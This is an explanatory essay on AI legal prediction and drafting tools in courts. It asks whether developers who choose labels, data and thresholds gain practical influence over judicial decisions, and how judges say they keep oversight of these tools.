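# Who Controls a Court's Decision When AI Developers Build the Tools: Human Oversight of Legal Prediction Systems

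## What legal prediction systems do in court, and who builds them

A legal prediction system is software that estimates a legally relevant outcome, such as a ruling, a sentence or a defendant's risk of missing court, or proposes a decision based on past cases. Judges in the United States consult these estimates when they decide on bail, sentencing and parole. Some Chinese courts run software that compares a draft judgment with earlier ones, and judges in several countries now have tools that summarise filings and write draft orders. The developer is whoever designs, trains or configures the system. This may be a company, a research group or a court's own technical staff, and many developers are neither judges nor lawyers.

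### Four kinds of system

Sorting legal prediction systems by what the judge sees and what the judge does next helps show who controls a decision.

Shortly before deciding on bail, sentence or parole, a judge receives a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or face rearrest. The judge considers it alongside the rest of the file. COMPAS, the best-known American example, is made by a for-profit company, Equivant (formerly Northpointe). Another, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up nine factors using whole-number weights, which seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these instruments, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that most of them use older statistical methods like this one. The only working system they found that uses advanced machine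 learning belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board. Both kinds of method produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as "high risk".

An outcome predictor takes a description of a case and returns the likely result: the winner, the charge, the article of law that applies or the length of the sentence. Researchers call this task legal judgment prediction, and it is older than most of the technology now used for it. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) describes a 1957 study by Kort that gave numerical values to the facts of US Supreme Court cases and computed the remaining decisions from them. An academic group under Katz later built a model of the same court that used only information available before each ruling. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes from 1816 to 2015.

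Such predictors are much more common in research than in commercial products. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports over a hundred recent papers that claim to predict court outcomes from text, and *The Law and NLP* (2023), a review of language-processing research on law, found that judgment prediction was the most common task. But McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, finds very few companies that sell judgment prediction as a service, and most commercial data-driven legal technology is aimed at lawyers. So judges ordinarily never see an outcome predictor's output, though a lawyer deciding whether to settle might.

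A similar-case recommender searches past judgments for ones that resemble the current case and shows them to the judge. Some recommenders add a deviation alert, a warning that appears when a draft judgment differs from what the system finds in similar past cases. The judge then changes the draft or keeps it as it is. In China, a state body, the High People's Court of Jiangsu province, introduced a platform of this kind. Unlike a risk score, which the judge receives while she is still deciding, a deviation alert appears after she has written down an answer and marks that answer as unusual.

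A drafting assistant summarises filings, writes research memos or drafts rulings for a judge to edit. It runs on a language model, a program that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing a drafting assistant from a start-up, Learned Hand, and that the legal research companies Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to supply AI tools to the US federal judiciary. Judges at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice use a system called Logos to produce case reports and draft decisions under human supervision, according to VEJA's *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*. Brazilian courts are unusually active in this field. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration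 there, counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts in its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). A drafting assistant gives no probability, so it predicts in a looser sense than a risk score does, but a draft order that grants or denies a motion is still a proposed decision.

With all four kinds, a judge still makes the decision. Wu found no court or vendor in the United States suggesting fully automated adjudication, in which a program's output takes legal effect without a judge's involvement. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not to replace it. Some of the people who build outcome predictors agree. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*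 (2022) argues that a machine should not replace a judge and cautions against using its own model to automate courts. It also objects to risk assessment of detainees in the United States and sentencing models in China, which are already in use and leave a judge in place.

### Formal authority and practical influence

Formal authority is the legal power to make the decision, and in court it belongs to the judge. Practical influence is how much the decision would have differed if the system had not been used or if its developer had built it differently.

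Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a simple notation for the first half of that comparison. D<sub>H</sub> is the decision a judge would make alone, and D<sub>H+M</sub> is the decision the same judge makes with the machine's advice. If the two differ, the system influenced that case. The second half compares the system as it stands with the same system under another design, to identify the developer's share of the influence.

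In a hypothetical bail hearing, a judge has ten minutes to decide whether a 24-year-old man charged with burglary will wait for trial at home or in jail. He has missed one court date before. She reads the file and leans towards release with a weekly check-in. Then she opens the risk report, which reads "high risk". When she goes back to the file, the missed date now looks like the start of a pattern, and she orders detention.

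The judge kept her formal authority. She heard the lawyers, signed the order and can give reasons for it, and nobody could have compelled her to detain the man. But the system had put his chance of missing court at 35%, and the developer had set the threshold for "high risk" at 30%. With a threshold of 40%, the report would have read "moderate risk" and the man would have gone home. The person who chose 30%, perhaps years earlier, has never heard of the defendant but had much of the practical influence over this decision.

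The example also shows how hard influence is to observe. If the judge had leaned towards detention from the start, the report and the order would have been the same, but the system would have changed nothing. Agreement between judge and system is therefore weak evidence of influence. Overall totals, by contrast, can hide influence that did occur. If a score moves ten defendants from release to detention and ten others from detention to release, the court's release rate stays the same, although twenty people have had a different outcome. Researchers cannot observe the same judge deciding the same case both with and without the score, so they have to estimate the difference by comparing groups of cases.

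Data-driven legal tools can influence a decision without recommending one. McBride calls them "engines of influence" and includes effects as slight as a search result steering someone's train of thought. She says a system that writes a first draft is bound to have some effect on the final document.

### Oversight, override and two kinds of bias

Courts that adopt these systems usually promise human oversight, meaning that a person can understand, check, reject or stop a system's output before it has legal effect. The most visible sign of oversight is the override, a judge's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. In the invented hearing, releasing the man despite his "high risk" label would have been an override if the report had also recommended detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that overrides are common with real risk scores, though there is little evidence on when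 they make decisions better or worse.

Even when a judge is free to disagree with a system, oversight can fail through what psychologists call automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence as one normally would. A judge who reads "high risk" and closes the file shows this bias. Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or proposal to pull later judgments toward it, even careful ones. A judge who sees the score first and then studies every page carefully may still end up closer to the score than she would have without it. Telling judges to check the output more thoroughly addresses automation bias fairly directly, but it does less against anchoring, because an anchored judge may already be checking thoroughly.

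The order of work matters more for anchoring. Folhapress' *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (2026) describes two judges in São Paulo who use language models in different ways. Guilherme Madeira Dezem reads the case and decides it before having the tool write a draft from one of his earlier models. He refuses to discuss the merits with the tool beforehand because he thinks that would bias the judge. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho makes his own initial analysis in complex cases. In repetitive ones, he sometimes enters only a general prompt, which includes positions he usually takes, and then he and his staff check the result against the file. He insists that everything gets checked, and there is no reason to doubt him, but in those cases the tool still makes the first proposal.

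The American judges whom Wu interviewed say they decide before they draft. One of them, the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez, also has an AI tool build a timeline of the case before a hearing, and he might ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He reviews the output and does his own preparation. Deciding first keeps the draft from influencing the decision, but an earlier AI summary could still influence it. If the summary left out an awkward fact, the judge may have decided without considering that fact.

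### How common use is now

The best figures for the United States come from a Northwestern University survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew a random sample of 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active federal judges, taking about 29% each of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed the questionnaire in early December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) had replied when it closed on 19 December. Rodriguez is a co-author, but only the Northwestern researchers saw the raw answers.

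Just over 60% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Another 38.4% had never used any of the tools on the list. Legal research was the most common task, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions. The same number said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5% said they used it to "inform decisions".

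The margin of error for the whole sample is about nine percentage points either way, and it does not reflect any bias in who chose to answer. Judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have been less likely to. Only six appeals judges responded, too few to support any conclusion about appeals courts. In answer to one question, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, but fifteen of these judges had reported using a tool in answer to another. The list of tools included only chatbots and legal research products, so a judge who reads a risk score at every bail hearing could truthfully have ticked "never".

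Judges reported that law clerks and other staff in their chambers used AI more than they did themselves. Of the judges, 39.8% said that staff used it for legal research, and a few said they did not know. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in chambers, while a fifth formally prohibited it. About 45% said that their court administration had offered no training. A clerk's memo can therefore include a language model's summary without the judge knowing.

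AI use is harder to measure in state courts, which hear most American cases. *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (LawNext, 2025) reports a Thomson Reuters Institute survey from the spring of 2025 in which 17% of 443 judges and court staff said their court was using generative AI. That figure is already old for this technology. A more recent survey of 135 judges in San Diego County had a response rate of 10 to 12%, and most were unwilling to discuss the subject, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

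Motta (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, that Brazilian judges' use of AI has soared. But only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, according to CNJ data.

In an earlier CNJ survey, 49% of the judges who replied had used generative AI tools, but nearly four in five of those users did so only rarely or occasionally, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Uso de inteligência artificial no Judiciário ainda é pouco frequente*. The survey had no sampling method, and the 1,681 judges who replied were 9.1% of the country's total, so it is a poor baseline for measuring growth.

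### The question of control

Formal authority stays with the judge in all of these courts, but writers dispute whether practical influence has moved, how far, and to whom. McBride describes legal technologies as "new seats of power" and asks how much say judges and lawyers have in the choice of training data, the design, and the tests a system must pass. Some writers argue that control passes to whoever makes those choices. Others hold that it remains with the judge who signs the decision, because she can reject the output and must answer for the result. A third group thinks influence is the wrong place to start, because certain decisions belong to a human being however well a machine might perform. Still others expect the answer to depend on whether courts can build, choose and test these tools themselves.

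## The view that control passes to whoever builds the system

People who think control passes to developers seldom mean that a programmer decides any particular case. They mean that a developer settles, in advance and for everybody, questions that a court or a legislature ought to settle. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can build a legal prediction system without making choices.
2. Many of these are choices of law or policy.
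3. Developers make them without legal training or a public mandate.
4. Judges act on the result.

Hardly anyone disputes that building a system requires choices. But the claim about training and mandate is false for many real systems, and how far judges act on the result varies by tool.

### Colorado's benefits software

The best-documented case comes from a welfare agency, not a court. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) examined the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to work out who qualified for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Such software keeps its rules in "decision tables", and a separate "rules engine" applies them to the facts of each application. In Colorado, state programmers wrote the tables, and a private company, EDS, built the engine.

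Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, which violated Colorado law. Some college students received food stamps even though they worked too few hours to qualify. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, compared with 5.5% nationally.

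Citron explains that programmers interpret a policy whenever they translate it into code, and that they usually know little about it. A yes-or-no question is also easier to code than a rule with exceptions. Federal law at the time limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, but with six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which referred to still more. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. That would create a new rule without the public notice and comment period that American agencies must normally provide before changing a rule.

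Caseworkers in Colorado had formal authority because they reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions, but this authority gave them little help. Programmers took a long time to correct known errors, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to work around them while they waited. In 2008 Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

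"Control" is an odd word for what these programmers had, because they had practical influence but were not pursuing any policy of their own. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which looks back at benefits systems of this period, attributes the wrong rules more often to mistakes or inattention. Today there may be no programmer who wrote the rules. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules.

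### The choices inside a risk score

Anyone with access to the code can show that a benefits rule was mistranslated by comparing it with the regulation. Most of the choices in a risk score have no such text to compare them with. Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, traces step by step how American sentencing tools are built and argues that developers make contested judgments about punishment throughout, mostly without guidance from law.

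People who hold this view begin with the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. A sentencing tool predicts recidivism, or return to crime, which a developer could define as a new conviction, a formal charge, an arrest or a missed meeting with a probation officer. Most tools count arrests, so a person who is arrested counts as a reoffender even if the prosecutor never files charges or a court later acquits them. American lawyers have argued for decades about whether uncharged or acquitted conduct should affect a sentence, and states treat it differently.

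The researchers who built Ohio's tools also collected data on convictions and probation violations, but settled on arrest largely because waiting for later outcomes would have lengthened the study. That is a sensible reason for a researcher, but it has nothing to do with whether an arrest should count against a defendant. Arrests measure policing as well as crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported, and that the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with a place's law enforcement resources.

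Some definitions depend on even finer judgments. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a Canadian tool, counts new charges for violent offences. Some of the people in its data were living in institutions, where a violent act might not lead to a charge, so the developers also counted incidents that their research assistants thought would have led to a charge outside an institution. The developer also decides how far ahead a tool predicts. Ohio's tools cover one year, COMPAS about two and the Canadian tool five.

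Developers also choose the data. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission drew its records from four of the state's 67 counties, while the Ohio team used 14 of 88 and tried to choose a varied set. Developers have to clean the records too. Eaglin imagines a file in which a 27-year-old has just completed a 100-year sentence. One researcher might discard the file, another might read the figure as ten years, and a third as one year.

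The inputs to a risk score are facts about the defendant, which in COMPAS include financial problems, unstable housing and crime in the family. Sentencing law in many places restricts the use of such facts. The legal scholar John Monahan observed in 2006 that the federal sentencing rules explicitly excluded almost every scientifically valid predictor of violence except criminal history. Those rules have since loosened. Eaglin looked for signs that developers had consulted state rules on permissible factors and found no references to them, though she allows that developers disclose too little for anyone to be certain. Pennsylvania's team chose factors that were common in existing tools and available in its own data.

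The developer must also decide how much each fact counts. Under the Burgess method, which dates from 1928, every factor adds one point. A later variant gives more points to stronger predictors. Developers now agree that the two methods predict about equally well, and most choose the Burgess method because it is easier to use. But an individual defendant may score higher under one method than the other. Some tools also count the same episode more than once, as a prior arrest and as a prior conviction.

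Some of these choices are technical, such as whether to discard a garbled record, which has little effect on most scores. But developers also choose which past conduct counts against a defendant and how heavily, and lawyers argue about those same questions in ordinary sentencing hearings. So for labels and inputs, it is hard to reject the claim that design choices are legal choices.

Developers make another such choice when they decide what fairness between groups means. A developer might want people labelled "high risk" to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, or might want the tool to make mistakes at the same rate for each race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that no model can do both, except in highly unusual circumstances such as when the groups reoffend equally often. Both aims are recognisable ideas of equal treatment, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

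### Who sets the threshold

In the invented bail hearing described earlier, whether one man went home depended on a threshold. A second invented example shows the effect on a whole court. Suppose that a court sees 1,000 defendants and that the system correctly estimates each one's risk of missing court. Of the defendants, 600 have a 10% risk, 300 have a 25% risk and 100 have a 50% risk. If the court released everyone, 185 would miss their date. The developer has to choose where "high risk" starts.

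| Cut-off | Defendants flagged | Flagged, would have missed court | Flagged, would have appeared | Not flagged, would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 125 | 275 | 60 |
| 40% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 135 |

The lower cut-off catches 75 more missed appearances but wrongly flags 225 more people, three for every extra missed appearance caught. The two versions use the same data and model, and their probabilities are equally accurate.

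The choice of cut-off depends on how bad one error is compared with the other. Let W be how many times worse a missed appearance is than a wrong flag, and let p be a person's risk of missing court. If a flag prevents the missed appearance, flagging that person avoids an expected harm of p × W and causes an expected harm of 1 − p. Flagging is therefore worthwhile only when W is greater than (1 − p)/p. For the group with a 25% risk, that threshold is 0.75/0.25, or 3, so anyone who thinks a missed appearance is more than three times as bad as a wrong flag should prefer the lower cut-off, and anyone who puts the ratio below three should prefer the higher one.

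A developer can calculate the 3-to-1 rate but cannot find out from the data whether it is acceptable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. The choice also depends on what the court does with the people flagged. If it texts them the day before the hearing, the 225 unnecessary messages do little harm, but if it jails them, 225 people who would have turned up lose their liberty. A company that sells one tool to many courts may not know which of these a given court will do.

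Judges already make this trade-off when they decide without a score, and they differ in how they make it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe stricter judges as more willing to jail people who would have done no harm, and lenient judges as more willing to release some who will. Letting each judge set the rate preserves this variation, while fixing the rate in software removes it from the label but not necessarily from the decisions. A rate that applies to every defendant works much like a general rule, and a legislature or a public body answerable to it has a better claim to set general rules than a software company. A judge could still depart from the rate for a particular defendant.

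### Display and later updates

Most tools do not show the judge a probability. Eaglin suggests that developers turn numbers into words partly because lay readers find probabilities awkward. With the 20% cut-off in the example, 300 of the 400 people labelled "high risk" have a 25% chance of missing court and the other 100 have a 50% chance, but a judge who sees only the label cannot tell the two groups apart. A judge may well also react differently to "three out of four people like this one come to court" than to "high risk", even when both describe the same estimate.

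A developer can also change the system after a court has adopted it. New data or new weights may move a defendant from "moderate" to "high" although nothing about the defendant has changed. Contini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions*, warns that the code a court uses may differ from the code an authority approved, because systems can keep learning by themselves. Most risk scores apply a fixed formula until somebody replaces it, but their code also differs from what was approved when a company issues a new version and nobody reviews it.

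### The same choices in a drafting assistant

A drafting assistant has no threshold, but its developer makes comparable choices. Often there are two developers. One company trains a general-purpose language model, called the base model, and another adapts it for courts. The second company chooses the base model but does not control how the first trained it, and may not know what text it was trained on.

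The company that adapts the model also writes standing instructions, which accompany every request and which the judge may never see. A model instructed to set out each side's best argument will write a different memo from one instructed to identify the decisive issue. The second model is doing part of the judging, and if it picks the wrong issue, its memo may give the arguments on the right one only a single line.

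Many drafting assistants also search a source library, a collection of statutes, rulings and other documents that the model draws on. Suppose the library used in an eviction case holds appeal rulings but few trial orders. If local tenants can rarely afford to appeal, most of those rulings will come from disputes that landlords thought worth appealing. A draft could then cite every ruling correctly and still misrepresent how trial judges handle evictions. The company could cause this without taking any view on housing law, simply by licensing the collection that was easiest to get.

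Choosing what goes into the library is fairly clearly a legal choice, because it is close to deciding which authorities a court will consider. Choosing a base model usually is not, although it may affect the drafts more. A simple calculation like the 3-to-1 rate cannot measure that effect. The court would have to run the same cases through two versions and compare the drafts, and repeat this whenever the company changed the base model.

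### When the software leaves no option

Contini's account of court technology helps support the premise that judges act on the result. He argues that a statute leaves room for interpretation, while software gives its users a "pre-packed" interpretation and enforces it every time they use the system. His two clearest examples involve ordinary software that makes no predictions.

In England and Wales, people who divorce set out their finances on an official document called Form E. The electronic version contained a faulty formula, which miscalculated the net assets in 3,638 cases during two periods between 2011 and 2015. The courts corrected the figures automatically in the 1,403 cases that were still open when the error was discovered. Contini reports that in the other 2,235, the parties had to reopen the procedure and submit their information again. For months neither the users nor the ministry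 had noticed the error, apparently because people assume that an official form adds up correctly.

The Italian example concerns a platform that runs civil proceedings nationwide and belongs to the Ministry of Justice. In March 2018 the ministry, without consulting anyone, stopped the uploading of judgments to a national database and shut off access to those already there. By law, judges decided whether to publish their judgments, but they could not use the database to do so while the ministry had it turned off. The database came back in July, after judges and bar associations had protested. Judges and clerks had helped design the platform over more than 15 years, but this gave them no say in whether the ministry shut the database down.

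Software can therefore constrain even a judge who does not defer to it. The Italian judges were constrained because they had no other way to do what the law allowed, not because they trusted the platform too much. A risk score is different, because a judge can read it and decide the opposite. Its developer gains practical influence only to the extent that judges follow it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. This is the argument's weakest point when applied to risk scores. The argument is less vulnerable for systems that control which documents a judge sees or which steps a judge can take.

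Contini also objects that a judge misled by a risk score is responsible for the decision, even though she had no way to check how the system produced the score. If an official form goes wrong, by contrast, the ministry that approved it can inspect the code, find the fault and take responsibility for it.

### Who the developers are

Some systems do come from private programmers with no public role, such as COMPAS and the widely used Level of Service Inventory, which the company Multi-Health Systems designed. But Eaglin also lists tools from the University of Cincinnati, charitable foundations, and the state sentencing commissions of Virginia and Pennsylvania. The two commissions had a public mandate. Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its commission to produce a risk tool, and Virginia's also specified that the tool should be based on a study of felons in Virginia.

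A mandate does not guarantee that anyone with legal authority has thought about a particular choice. Eaglin found no explanation from Pennsylvania's commission or the company behind COMPAS for using rearrest as the label. Colorado's programmers worked for the state and still got its rules wrong. Legal training would not always have been enough. A lawyer might have caught the false limits on cancer patients, but would have needed some knowledge of statistics to see what a 20% cut-off does.

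The premise therefore needs rewording, because what matters is whether someone entitled to decide the question knew it existed and decided it. Eaglin's evidence suggests that often nobody did. Developers also have their own reasons to prefer one answer, since data that are cheap and easy to obtain make a tool cheaper to build, whether or not they suit a state's sentencing policy.

### Where the power might go

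Writers who worry that judges will lose some control disagree about who gains it. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, worry that control will become concentrated. England has 3,174 judicial posts spread across the country, and judges can correct one another. One judge's bias harms that judge's cases, whereas a fault in a system that every judge uses affects all of their cases at once, with no colleague of a different outlook to notice it. Valvoda and colleagues think that one or two providers could come to dominate the market, which may concentrate control further. They also note that the people who run such a system feel the consequences of its decisions much less than a trial judge does.

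They most fear that judges will be replaced, which no court described so far has attempted. They accept that human review reduces the danger, though it takes more time and money. But control can become concentrated even if judges stay. If a hundred judges read summaries from the same tool, and the tool regularly leaves out the same kind of fact, their decisions will all share that defect.

In China the worry about companies has come from inside the legal profession. In 2022 the law professor Zhang Linghan warned against "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". Chen cited the warning in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, along with a report from the information centre of the Supreme People's Court. According to the report, the "smart court" system reached the desk of every working judge. It recommended laws, drafted documents and altered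 what it identified as human errors in verdicts, and it had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third.

Zhang's statement warns of a shift in power but does not measure it. The report also suggests that power could move to the top of the judiciary. The court's own information centre was describing, with some pride, a system that connects every judge in the country. If senior court officials set its requirements, an individual judge may lose influence to them as much as to a supplier. The Italian ministry's conduct raises a similar concern about the executive.

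Winter, in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, expects power to move to the legislature. The argument concerns a future AI that equals or surpasses humans in everything relevant to judging. Winter reasons that courts run by such a system would have less democratic legitimacy, so legislators would feel entitled to write more detailed laws and leave the courts less discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislature for the law or for the choice of system, which would push legislators to control the courts more closely. Judicial independence would shrink even if no company sought influence. Winter acknowledges that this is speculation about a technology that would replace judges, and it applies only loosely to a judge reading a risk score.

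Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, describes a two-way relationship between courts and technology. Courts that adopt algorithms expose themselves to the "ordering power" of technology, which then shapes how they work. But courts also decide legal disputes about algorithms, and in doing so they regulate the people who make them, so a developer who shapes one judge's work may later be a defendant before another judge.

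### Legislatures and court administrators choose too

The main reply to the developer-control view is that judges never made all of these choices. Legislators passed "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders, partly because studies had shown that past crime predicts future crime. Sentencing commissions built criminal history into their guidelines as a measure of risk. A mandatory minimum sentence leaves a judge less freedom than any risk score now in use. When court administrators buy a tool, they also adopt its threshold. On this account, software gives public bodies one more way to guide judges, as they have always done.

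The reply is most convincing in Virginia. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the state's legislature introduced risk assessment mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Elected politicians chose that aim, and a public commission built the tool to serve it. If judges then sent fewer people to prison because of the score, the legislature would have influenced them at least as much as the statisticians did.

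Eaglin answers that policy judgments are harder to see in a risk score than in a statute. Anyone can read a three-strikes law and see that a third conviction triggers the penalty. In a risk score, the same judgment is a weight or a cut-off that few people know about, and if a company keeps its formula secret, the legislature may not know about it either. Developers can also affect what public bodies choose. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts, where officials formally decided on benefits policies, but information technology specialists talked them out of some because they would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

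Winter thinks algorithms may have the advantage of "transparency of options", meaning that a model can show policymakers the consequences of each option before they choose. Winter's example is a bail algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, it could reduce missed appearances and rearrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances or rearrests. The researchers could also set it to match the crime rate under the judges' decisions while jailing 40.8% fewer African Americans. A legislature could not get such a list of options from several hundred judges who each follow their own instincts.

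These results are simulated, and the benefit depends on someone presenting the options to a body entitled to choose. In the invented court, if the developer provides the table with both cut-offs, the legislature or the court can decide whether three wrong flags are worth one missed appearance. If the developer picks the 20% cut-off and supplies only the label "high risk", the court may use the tool for years without learning that there was a choice of cut-off.

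## The view that the judge who signs the decision keeps control

Judges who speak publicly about using AI tend to say that the decision is still theirs. They don't deny that developers make choices. But judges have relied on other people's summaries, research and drafts for generations, and few people have concluded that the people who did that work controlled the court. On this view, a judge keeps control by directing the work, checking it and answering for the result.

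### The comparison with a law clerk

An American law clerk is typically a recent law graduate who researches and drafts for one judge. Many courts also employ research attorneys, who do similar work for several judges. When the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a drafting assistant, its spokesman Rob Oftring said that such staff had long supported judges, and that their help "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The law professor Daniel Solove made the same comparison in fewer words, in a question printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* (2026): "Claude is just a law clerk." (Claude is a language model made by the company Anthropic.)

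Clerks already draft opinions, sometimes whole ones, and judges sign them. If that is acceptable, a judge can decide a case without writing the ruling.

This view also depends on where a ruling gets its force. Orin Kerr, the law professor who answered Solove, calls judicial opinions "exercises of formal government power". A three-judge panel's ruling binds lower courts because the panel had the power to issue it and followed the formalities, regardless of which judge signed it or whether any did. Kerr was explaining why scholarship is different, since readers expect a scholar's own view, and he does not endorse AI-written opinions. His point also concerns only formal authority. If the panel had adopted a clerk's memo unread, the ruling would be just as binding, but the clerk would have had most of the practical influence.

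The view also depends on judges having a reason to read what they sign, and its holders say accountability gives them one. The 2025 guidance for English judges, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, stresses that they are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. Rodriguez, the Texas federal judge, mentions risks to a judge's reputation and reversal rate. If a judge misses a mistake, the losing party can appeal, and the higher court can correct it regardless of who wrote the draft.

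Many judges have no clerk. Birss (2024) pointed out in *The Impact and Value of AI for IP and the Courts* that in England and Wales, young lawyers called judicial assistants summarise cases for the Court of Appeal, but the system could not afford them for the judges who hear most cases. AI summaries could give those judges similar help. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026) argues that overworked courts are the real concern. This is a good reason to want the tools, but it makes the comparison less reassuring, because an overworked judge without clerks has the least time to check a draft and nobody else in chambers to do it.

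### How Birss, Rodriguez and Smith use AI

In September 2023 Sir Colin Birss, then a judge of the Court of Appeal, told a Law Society conference that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. He called it "jolly useful" and took "full personal responsibility" for the text, according to a same-day account by the law firm Ashfords (2023). He had been about to write the paragraph himself, so he knew what it should contain and could tell whether the answer was acceptable.

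According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), Birss, now Chancellor of the High Court, uploads each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for clarity and consistency, and has hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would go too far. In both uses he knows his own answer before he sees the machine's. The one-page summaries he proposed in 2024 would instead reach the judge before the hearing, though he expected judges to read the papers in the normal way as well.

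In 2024, Judge Rodriguez decided part of a challenge to a Texas election law after a trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes how, after his chambers had published its findings, he asked Merlin, a document-search tool running an early Claude model, to draft findings on one of the same claims. Only two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant, and some of the rest concerned parties he had already dismissed from the case. He then wrote a much more detailed prompt, and the second draft impressed him. To get that draft, however, he had to put some of his own judgments about the facts and claims into the prompt.

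At that time he did not use AI to draft any order that he filed. According to Wu, he now sometimes does, but only after reaching his decision and in areas of law he knows particularly well. Rodriguez accepts that a judge might become "anchored" to a machine's answer. He still thinks judges, not court administrators, should decide how to use these tools, since judges are already trusted with life-or-death decisions. He adds that a careless judge can copy the winning side's brief without AI.

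In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and Mississippi, commented on an interview Rodriguez had given about using AI in an election case. The court was not sure that this was the case it was reviewing. It wrote that the public must not perceive that judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). A judge who decides before consulting the AI meets that concern only if the public knows and believes that the judge did so.

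In August 2026 Sarah Smith, a trial judge in Madison County, Illinois, added a statement on her own AI use to her standing order, the document that sets out how she runs her cases. In it, she describes AI as a "productivity tool" for jobs such as editing and summarising, and says her decisions are "never delegated to AI". She told the National Law Review that she uses a research product, CoCounsel, to look up law, organise complex cases and test rulings for weaknesses. Finding the facts and applying the law to them remain her job. She already required lawyers to tell their opponents about certain uses of AI, and thought it unfair to expect less of herself.

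Her statement goes further than the rules in Los Angeles, where judges must consider disclosing their use of generative AI but don't have to disclose it. A litigant still can't learn from a general statement whether the tool affected a particular ruling.

Smith also wants to reduce the stigma around the technology. In *Against AI-shaming*, published in November 2026, the law professor Lawrence Lessig criticises the shaming of people who write with AI, although he does not write with it himself. He discussed the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* on 4 December.

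### Where a vendor's tool differs from a clerk

A judge usually picks her own clerks, who have studied law and work only for her. She can question them, learn their weaknesses and discipline them. Smith, by contrast, uses CoCounsel because it recently became available in her jurisdiction. Courts in ten states already use Learned Hand, the tool being tested in Los Angeles. The tool's founder is a former federal law clerk, so the vendor has some knowledge of law, but no single judge supervises the product as she would a clerk.

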